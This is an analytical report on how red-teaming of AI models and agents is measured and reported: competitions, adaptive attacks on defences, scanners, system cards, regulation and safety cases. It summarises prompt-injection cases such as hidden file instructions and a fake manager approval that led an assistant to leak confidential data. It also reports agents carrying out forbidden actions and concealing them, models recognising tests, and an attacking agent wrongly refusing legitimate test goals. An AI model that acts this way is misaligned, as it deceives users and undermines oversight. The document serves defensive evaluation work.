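Much of the evidence about what people can find comes from competitions that offer prize money for breaking AI models. Gray Swan, the firm behind the attacker Shade, ran two large ones with government institutes and AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which people tried to make agents break their own rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later three-week contest that allowed only indirect prompt injections and required people to hide the attack from the user.

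| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Target models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the 2025 contest, an automated judge gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts. In the injection contest, most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply concealed this from the user. An agent that carried out the forbidden action but told the user about it usually counted as having resisted.

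The published success rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack counts as successful only if the target also conceals the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable target, carried out the forbidden action on about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, for a success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%, but it concealed the action only about 24% of the time, so it must have carried out the action on roughly 2% of attempts. A company that mainly wants to know whether its agent will delete a file needs the rate of harmful action.

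Success rates per scenario were much higher. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Participants in the 2025 contest broke every model in every scenario.

Both studies also tested whether attacks that broke one model worked on others. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks. The 44 that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues likewise found that attacks on robust models transferred best. Their collection of 4,700 attacks also worked on models that weren't in the contest.

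The researchers infer that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. But the 44 attacks came from the minority of scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed, and those scenarios may be easier to break on any model, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Either way, resisting every attack collected from weak models is poor evidence that a strong model is secure.

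### Why competition rates differ from laboratory rates

In a laboratory test, the tester sets the number of attempts per goal, whereas competitors decide when to stop. A competitor who breaks a scenario on the fiftieth attempt and then stops has a success rate of 2%. If the same person instead goes on to send 50 variations of the working attack and half succeed, the rate rises to 26%, although the target hasn't changed.

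The studies also calculate success rates differently. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions and report an average rate of 12.7%, whereas the table's 3.4% is the share of attempts that succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for a verdict, so any unsubmitted success counts as a failure. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

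The 2025 contest gave prizes for total successes as well as for speed and first successes, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to reuse it. In the injection contest, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, but with so much reuse, this doesn't show that people kept finding new weaknesses.

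Participants choose whether to enter, and the 50 most active people in the injection contest accounted for about 88% of the activity. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to test its classifiers, most of whom had jailbreaking experience, and that some never took part. A competition's success rate therefore doesn't describe either ordinary users or the best possible attackers. Several models might have looked noticeably safer if the person who wrote the 63 attacks had not entered.

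Comparisons between models within one contest are sounder. In the injection contest, participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the ranking stayed largely stable. The absolute rates are harder to apply to a product. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to cause, which would make attacks easier than in real life, but they had only one message. The organisers also had developers' additional filters switched off.

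Later contests may not be comparable with earlier ones. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes. The company's chief executive told Fortune that every model on the public platform now has guardrails. He also thinks fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). If fewer capable people enter, attack success rates could fall even if the models don't improve.

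### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences included special instructions, additional training, filters and hidden checks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, typically after testing with fixed lists of attacks or automated attackers that weren't designed for the specific defence.

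For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attacker they thought most likely to succeed, adapted it to the defence and gave it a large computing budget. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. The rate against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%, and the most resistant of four filters still failed 71% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the judge. The results show that the defences can be broken, but they can't be used to rank the defences because the tests used different benchmarks.

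One control shows how misleading a test with no successful attacks can be. A standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without any added defence, but the automated attacker succeeded against the same model on 75% of tasks, using at most 800 queries per task.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Both people and an automated attacker tried to break 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person broke each of the 29, while the automated attacker broke 20 (69%).

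This compares a crowd with a single run of one program. If 100 people each independently had only a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, even though every member of the crowd was far weaker than the program. The researchers expect their attacker would also have done much better with several independent runs, because its results varied widely.

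Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the automated attacker, and the other two did worse than the attacker. People also spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios. The result is therefore weak evidence that a skilled individual beats this attacker, and better support for using many different people. Attackers have also improved since 2025.

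In the same competition, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with a defence called Spotlighting, higher than the 28.8% that succeeded without it. Spotlighting may have made the model more vulnerable, but the difference could also be because different people attacked the two versions or because participants reused attacks that had already worked. A laboratory test could separate these explanations by sending the same attacks to both versions.

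### What each kind of tester contributes

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team came to rely on both automation and people. As the number of products grew, testing everything by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates attacks, runs them and scores the replies. PyRIT lets testers try many more strategies and repeat each one often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. A developer can also rerun an automated attacker after a fix, whereas a person who repeats a test has learned from the previous one.

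An automated attacker can succeed repeatedly without searching widely. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), an attacker based on Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into a deliberately vulnerable computer system in 85% of runs. It never tried using credentials found in one service to enter another, so it could miss any weakness that required this. Further runs would mostly have confirmed what it had already found. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

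According to the Microsoft team, people are most valuable for deciding what to test and what counts as harm. The same model poses different risks as a creative-writing assistant and as a tool that summarises patient records. In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software to test whether it could carry out a scam by voice, which existing benchmarks didn't measure. In another, testers played users in emotional distress. Such users aren't attacking anything, so training an attacker model to write jailbreaks wouldn't reward it for imitating them.

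Some faults lie outside the model. The team found that an outdated component in a video-processing product could give an attacker access to internal systems. Red-teaming also needs people with specialist knowledge as judges. The team found language models adequate for recognising hate speech or sexual content, but less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

The paper describes one company's experience and doesn't measure how many faults people and automation each found. Language models now also do some of the work it assigns to people, such as writing goals. Padmakumar and colleagues had a model write goals in bulk, but it started from a person's description of the harm. Given the goal of disclosing a customer's address, the model could produce hundreds of variations. A shop employee might realise that it is just as dangerous to tell a customer's violent ex-partner which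 branch the customer will collect a parcel from. A judge looking for the customer's address would also miss this, because the reply doesn't contain it.

### Equal budgets and different faults

A fair comparison would give both kinds of tester the same targets, goals, information and budget. How the budget is measured can decide which does better, because an equal number of attempts favours people, who can think about each one for longer, while equal time favours a program that makes thousands of attempts while a person writes a few. Nasr and colleagues say their comparison would have been more reliable if every participant had made the same number of attempts on each scenario.

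Human effort is also hard to measure afterwards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses testers' own reports of how long they took to develop a jailbreak. It counts queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier, to exclude people who may have been using their access for something else. The rule is sensible, but a different threshold would change the number of attempts and therefore any rate calculated from it.

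Two testers with equal budgets and equal success rates may still have found different faults. Suppose human testers attacked the 500 goals in the invented report and achieved 20 of them, matching the attacker model's success rate of 4%. The human test would have added little if it achieved the same 20 goals, but if the two sets of goals didn't overlap, each test would have missed at least half of the achievable goals.

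*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated tester on how many distinct, confirmed faults it finds per unit of time, which categories of threat those faults cover and how often each fault recurs in repeated trials. Experts check a sample for false positives. To compare the faults that automated and human testers find, researchers could apply the same measures to people and publish both lists.

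### Estimating what both testers missed

With two lists, a company could try to estimate how many faults are on neither. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose the attacker model finds 20 distinct faults, people find 15, and 10 are on both lists. People found half of the attacker's faults. If they also found half of all the faults that exist, the total is about 30. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered. In general, if the testers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

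*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The estimate assumes that one tester is no more likely to find a fault if the other has found it. That is doubtful, because some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a target has 20 easy faults, of which each tester finds 80%, and 80 hard ones, of which each finds 5%. Each tester would find about 20 faults, and about 13 would be on both lists. The formula gives a total of 31, which suggests that four faults remain, when in fact 73 do.

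The estimate will also be too low if the testers share knowledge, because their lists will overlap too much. This can happen if developers trained the attacker on attacks from human competitions, or if both testers know the same published techniques. The estimate will be too high if each tester specialises in faults that the other rarely looks for. It excludes faults that neither tester could find, such as those in a setting that the test left out.

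The target must also stay the same throughout, and someone has to decide when two successful attacks exploit the same fault. If all attacks that use fiction count as one fault, the lists will overlap more than if each story counts separately. False positives usually appear on only one list, so they raise the estimate. Chance can also shift the estimate considerably when the lists are short. In the first example, seven shared faults would give an estimate of 15 undiscovered faults, while 13 shared faults would give an estimate of one.

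This calculation doesn't work if it counts broken scenarios instead of faults. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, people broke all 29 scenarios and the automated attacker broke 20 of them, so the overlap is 20. The formula gives 29 × 20 / 20 = 29, which is just the number of scenarios in the comparison.

A company can learn from the overlap without estimating the total. In the first example, the attacker model found 10 of the 15 faults that people had found. Those 15 serve as a positive control, and the 95% confidence interval for the attacker's detection rate is 38% to 88%. This interval applies only to the kind of faults people find, and the attacker may do worse on harder ones. If it had found only two of the 15, the company would have good reason to doubt that its failures on the other goals showed an absence of faults.

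## What red-teaming reports tell deployers and what they leave out

To interpret a red-teaming result, a deployer needs to know which attacker was used, how many attempts it made, how the judge scored them and which system it attacked. Developers publish some of these details in their system cards. Commercial testing services can attack a company's finished product, but their reports omit other details.

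### System cards from three developers

The table compares what three developers disclosed about automated attacks in documents from autumn 2026. The first column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last comes from Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | GPT-Red and other attacker models | Gray Swan's Shade, and attacks people wrote in competitions | An automated red-teaming system |
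| Attacker's training | Some attackers supplied no training data for Astra | Shade trained against earlier Claude models | Rewarded for finding new techniques |
| Attempts | Jailbreaks: results at several budgets. Injections: average per attempt | Shade: 200 per scenario. Competition attacks: up to 15 | Up to 150 per scenario, in a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Range of attacks | Fixed jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity | 1,804 competition attacks in 37 scenarios | No list of strategies or coverage figures |

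The last entry for Gemini is Damianakis and Psounis' reading of Google's report. Their paper also shows that Google published at least one result for a single technique, in its test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is useful because it identifies a weakness to guard against. But a reward for new techniques shows only what Google wanted the attacker to do. A deployer would need coverage figures to know how many techniques the attacker tried.

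None of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 used an attacker that was both new to the model and able to adapt to it. Its tests of Astra fix that weakness by using adaptive attackers that hold multi-turn conversations and had not been used to produce training data. OpenAI describes these attackers as "quite different from the attackers used for training". Astra passes a test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, so the failure rate is the attack success rate over *n* attempts (ASR@*n*). OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models.

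A second test uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker that wasn't used in training. Attacker models wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says this is why those models score lower. The comparison therefore exaggerates Astra's progress. In its launch announcement, OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those requests in the same way, part of the gap comes from how they were chosen.

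For prompt injection, OpenAI again used GPT-Red's methods both to train the model and to test it. Indirect injections succeeded on 0.21% of attempts against Astra, about an eighteenth of the rate against Sol. An attacker with that average success rate who made 100 independent attempts in each scenario would break between 0.2% and 19% of scenarios, depending on how evenly the successes are spread across scenarios.

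Progress can look different on an outside benchmark. In the passage that Schneier quotes, attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The lowest rate for a model from outside Anthropic was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark, while the rate for Anthropic's Opus 5 was 2.0%. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own older injection tests because recent models score at or near the maximum on them.

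OpenAI scores replies in the jailbreak tests by whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request, but its description of the tests gives no error rate for the grader. In December 2025, OpenAI investigated a drop in GPT-5.2 Instant's jailbreak score and found that the grader had caused some of the apparent failures.

### The model a customer receives

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable and as Mythos, which only vetted customers can use directly. It ran its standard safety evaluations for the 5.1 generation on Mythos 5.1, although most customers receive Fable 5.1. The results may therefore overstate how often Fable gives harmful replies about biology or cybersecurity, where its safeguards are stricter than those in Mythos.

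The reply can also come from an older model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and when they block a biology request, Opus 5 does. If the classifiers block a share *b* of attacks, the success rate against the whole system is

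ASR = (1 − *b*) × *p*_F + *b* × *p*_O

where *p*_F is the success rate of the attacks that reach Fable and *p*_O that of the blocked attacks on the older model. Suppose the classifiers block 90% of attacks, 5% of the rest succeed against Fable, and 2% of the blocked ones succeed against the older model. The overall rate is 2.3%, and almost four-fifths of the successes come from a model that the deployer may not know it is using.

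Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and considers the new safeguards equally robust. The drop in blocks alone doesn't show that they are, because it could happen if the classifiers raised fewer false alarms or if they missed more attacks.

Some tests leave out the safeguards. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra without the classifiers it uses in production, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as an agent without its production safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test Anthropic reports. A customer with the production safeguards should see fewer successful attacks, but can't calculate how many fewer from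 tests run without them.

Customers of the same model may also face different refusal rules. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when an account looks risky. For its successor, GPT-6.2, OpenAI planned to relax cybersecurity refusals only for a separately approved group, according to thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the new system card at length. A deployer therefore needs to know which kind of account the testers used.

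Red-teaming results go out of date quickly. OpenAI added the cheaper GPT-6 Sol to Astra's system card on 22 September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, is a separate card for an updated version, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers another Sol. A company that spent three months building a product on Sol could launch it on a model that didn't exist when it read the first report.

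Newer versions aren't always more robust. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". So Astra's strong September results were poor evidence about its successor.

Newer models may also recognise tests more often. Explicit suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

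### A commercial scan of 674 attacks

In May 2026, the security firm Dreadnode described an agent that runs red-teaming scans from plain-language instructions. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with an 85% success rate. Llama Scout is an open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

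The scan had 68 goals, all about harmful content or bias. It used three types of attack and five ways of transforming the request, such as encoding it or giving the target a persona. Trying every combination on every goal would have taken 1,020 attacks, so the agent must have skipped some. The 85% is probably a rate per attack. Two of the three attack types succeeded every time, so if either had been used on every goal, the rate per goal would have been 100%.

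The attacking agent also sometimes refused to carry out attacks. Dreadnode's Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model running the agent can mistake a legitimate test for a harmful request, especially on subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. Dreadnode therefore used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge. A deployer should ask how many goals the attacker refused. If the report omits these refusals or counts them as failed attacks, the model being tested can appear safest on the most dangerous subjects.

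If one model is both attacker and judge, it may also make the same mistakes in both roles about what counts as harmful. Dheekonda also acknowledged that nobody has formally compared the agent with expert human testers, and that a comprehensive assessment would take days.

### Why a framework label doesn't show coverage

The Dreadnode agent automatically labels its findings with categories from compliance frameworks, including a list of ten major risks from the security organisation OWASP, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and a risk management guide from the US standards institute NIST. These labels help a compliance team file the findings and assign someone to fix them.

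Attacks are labeled after they take place, but measuring coverage means starting from each item in the framework and counting the tests that addressed it. Suppose the 25 successful attacks in the invented report fell into four of a framework's ten categories. The other six would look the same in the report, with no findings, even if the attacker had made 1,000 failed attempts in one and none in another.

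This kind of test also can't cover some items. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list includes software supply chain weaknesses, which an attacker model won't find by sending messages to a chatbot. Much of NIST's guide concerns how an organisation assigns responsibility and manages risk, so a successful jailbreak can be relevant to a section of the guide without showing whether the organisation follows it. To claim coverage, a tester would have to list every item, the goals and valid attempts for each, and the items left untested.

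Help Net Security warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings and automatic compliance tags is easy to mistake for security. Someone still has to decide which findings are real, which matter for the product and which are only artifacts of the scoring.

The choice of attack can change a scan's result more than anything in the compliance labels. Promptfoo, the maker of an open-source testing tool, scanned GPT-5.2 in about 30 minutes. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, the attack success rate was 4.3% at baseline, 61.0% with a single-message strategy and 78.5% with a strategy that uses several turns. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* reports that GPT-5.2 Instant had a safety score of 0.878 on OpenAI's own jailbreak test, a failure rate of 12.2%. OpenAI had made that test harder by removing requests that all its models consistently handled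 safely. A deployer could therefore have read accurate failure rates of 4%, 12% and 79% for the same family of models, depending on the test.

### GreyZone and tests of whole applications

When a scan finds nothing, the product may have resisted the attacks or the scanner may have been unable to deliver an effective attack. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) offers a way to separate these explanations by testing the scanners. Its 46 attack scenarios target ten open-source applications, including a coding assistant, a trading agent and an online shop. Each scenario specifies a security rule, a violation for the scanner to cause, the scanner's access and a program that checks whether the violation took place.

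In one of the shop scenarios, the attacker is an outside seller who can write product reviews but can't see customers' orders. The seller tries to make a buyer's agent e-mail them customer data. A program checks outgoing e-mails for the real data. Zhou and colleagues record technical failures separately from failed attacks.

Zhou and colleagues have connected four scanning services to the benchmark, and the first results are two case studies of one service, Promptfoo. In the first, Promptfoo posed as a colleague and tried to get a coding agent to reveal a secret key. It sent all ten messages it was allowed, and the agent never disclosed the key. They conclude that Promptfoo failed to demonstrate the attack under these conditions, and that this doesn't show the agent is secure.

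The second application was an office assistant that could exchange messages with a private agent holding a confidential memo. Ordinary employees had no access to the private agent. Promptfoo used an employee's account, and its first three messages failed. It then claimed that a manager had given approval, and the assistant accepted this without checking. In the fifth round, the assistant obtained three confidential values from the private agent and posted them to the group.

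This failure depended on how the application was built. The assistant had access that the employee lacked, and the software didn't require proof of the approval. A test of the underlying model alone would have included no private agent to reach and no permissions to misuse, so a low attack success rate in that test couldn't have ruled out the failure.

The two cases, one success and one failure in different applications with different target models, don't give a success rate for Promptfoo. Zhou and colleagues also replaced some outside services with simulated ones so they could repeat each test from the same starting point. If they complete all 46 scenarios with each service, a deployer could use the results as a positive control.

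### How a deployer's changes affect the result

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's developer gives a model, can affect how the model handles harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled these requests better on claude.ai, whose system prompt contains safety instructions, than through its programming interface with no system prompt, in both single-message and longer tests. A company that builds through the interface gets no such instructions unless it writes them.

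Red-teaming results also depend on the tools and software around the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5's clean result in the browser scenarios came from Anthropic's own software, so a deployer who connects the model to a different browser tool can't assume that the result still applies. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says that much of OpenAI's protection for GPT-5.6 runs on OpenAI's servers, so companies that build agents need equivalent controls where their own agents run. NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in that advice, but the advice is sound for any action that an agent takes outside the model developer's systems.

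Attackers can also hide instructions in documents. VentureBeat describes a test by the security firm PromptArmor of Cowork, an Anthropic product that can work with files in a folder the user chooses. One such instruction, in a file, got Cowork to send out private data through a connection that its restrictions allowed. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, so switching to the stronger model didn't remove the weakness.

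Filters and other added defences can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis tested three published defences, one at a time, on 351 scenarios in which their attacker had broken an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B. For each scenario, they repeated one successful injection unchanged.

| Defence | Injections that worked again |
|---|---|
| DRIFT | 2.6% |
| Progent | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 8.3% |

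These figures are lower limits because the attacker, unlike Nasr and colleagues' attackers, had no chance to adapt to the defences. The three defences also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points, which a table of attack success rates wouldn't show.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a company's own examples, changes the model's weights, so earlier red-teaming results describe a different model. Even training intended to improve security can have side effects. Damianakis and Psounis, citing Anthropic's system card, report that training Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to obey malicious instructions in text that a user had pasted. A customer's fine-tuning for tone or product knowledge may have a smaller or larger effect, and the only way to find out is to test the fine-tuned model.

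The company in the invented report could first send the 25 successful attacks to its finished product to learn whether its own instructions and filters stop them. It would still need new attack goals for everything it had added, because an attacker model without access to the product's order database couldn't have tested ways to misuse it.

### What developers have to disclose, and to whom

Much of what developers publish began as a voluntary commitment. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that the company then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, in apparent violation of such promises.

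The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, entitles regulators to more information about adversarial testing than companies that build on a model. The Act calls such a company a "provider" of an AI system and reserves "deployer" for an organisation that uses one. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. The developer must also give companies that want to build on the model separate information that helps them understand its capabilities and limitations. The required minimum includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and training data, but not attack success rates.

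Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing. The documentation they prepare for regulators includes a detailed description of this testing. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice also send the AI Office a safety report on each such model, but they publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

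California's SB 53, signed in 2025, gives the public more. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The summary doesn't have to cover smaller risks, such as a shop's assistant disclosing a customer's address, so the shop would have to ask the developer for evidence or run its own tests.

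## Using red-team results in an argument that a deployment is safe

A red-teaming report gives a deployer evidence, but a launch decision also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the product. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them. The paper uses a definition that requires a compelling case, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

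The shop might claim in its safety case that customers can't use the assistant to get one another's addresses. A red-team result would be part of the evidence. The shop would also have to explain why the attackers, goals and settings in the test were at least as demanding as those the assistant will face.

### From a red team's effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument that an imaginary AI assistant is safe to deploy. Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend) cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold.

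Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to as many as they can, in any order. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of answered requests against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Banning accounts would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer adds time to a red-teamer's recorded time instead of closing the account. To estimate how much time to add, a separate team tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

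An "uplift model" then converts time into harm. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of people who try each year, *D* is the damage from one success, *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards change *p*. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day and needs *E*(*r*) extra days to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. The chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards then equals the chance after *r*/*Q* days without them.

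The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect. A hundred people try to cause the harm each year. Each needs 200 answers at ten a day, and anyone who gets them all has a 10% chance of succeeding.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| Safeguards add 40 days, as the red team estimates | 60 | 10 | 1 |
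| Safeguards add only 10 days for real attackers | 30 | 40 | 4 |

The developer subtracts the harm it would expect without the assistant. If that is half a success per year, the assistant appears to add another half a success per year, but it would add three and a half if the last row were correct.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of them from expert judgement. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For example, the model assumes that people attempt the harm independently and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. However, developers can choose versions of the assumptions that overstate the risk.

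In case the estimate turns out to be wrong, the developer also has red-teamers keep attacking after release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example inputs, risk took three months to exceed the threshold because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. The researchers warn that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly.

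### Steps that depend on the red team's skill

The estimate of added time is too high if real attackers get past the safeguards faster than the red team does. The estimate of time added by bans can also be too high, because criminals may obtain accounts in ways that testers legally can't. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts to adjust for this.

The developer's response after release also depends on the red team. In the simulation, the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month begins only when it notices the rising risk. The red team therefore has at most two months to discover a jailbreak that attackers are already using.

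Clymer and colleagues make this dependence an explicit claim in the safety case: individual red-teamers must be more competent on average than individual novices, with competitive resources and good incentives. To support this claim, the developer hires contractors with proven skill at evading safeguards, pays them well for successes and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. The contractors may use anything a novice could, including other AI models.

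Comparing averages is too weak if one exceptional attacker can publish a jailbreak for others to copy. The developer partly addresses this by having red-teamers search social media and black markets for new methods. This search could still miss a group that kept its jailbreak secret.

### Objections and a later application

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance, object that AI safety cases concentrate on tests at the time of release. They note that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not simply because test flights don't crash. They mainly criticize an earlier framework that Clymer wrote with different co-authors. The misuse example partly meets the objection because it includes testing after release, but it has little about how the developer built the model. Some of its claims, such as that the harmful requests are representative,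 are also supported only by "expert assessment".

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further, arguing that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and they use the term "paper safety" for a case written only to confirm a decision.

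*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely measure what people could achieve with conventional tools such as web search, so a harmful reply doesn't show how much the AI model added to people's ability to cause harm. The uplift model includes this baseline, but experts have to estimate it.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures attackers' costs for commercial models. The researchers combined 67 known jailbreaking techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in one of five areas of serious misuse.

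| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Only a minimum |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Only a minimum |

Both dollar figures are far below the $30,000 limit for novices, although they are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. Cost estimates also depend on the attacker's skill. In the table, the share of attacks on Grok that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% when an expert chose the combinations, so an estimate based on random search would greatly overstate such an expert's costs.

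The zeros are weaker evidence than the high counts. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies. UK government testers, who had inside information, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI worked to block those, so the results are consistent, but they show how much the outcome of a test can depend on the attacker.

FAR.AI's judge also missed 23.6% of real successes when checked against human labels, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates applied evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to reach a measured 75%. The judge probably misses fewer clear successes than borderline ones, or it couldn't have counted 385 attacks on Grok as successes. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change the ranking of models, but a safety argument that relies on finding no successful attacks needs a more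 sensitive judge than a ranking does.

### Positive controls

An attacker model has no professional record or financial incentives that could support a safety case, so testers have to measure its skill with a positive control, a target with known weaknesses. If the attacker finds those weaknesses, the testers know that the attacks reached the target, that the attacker could exploit such weaknesses and that the judge could recognise success. In FAR.AI's study, Grok and Gemini in effect served as positive controls for the attacks that failed on the other two models.

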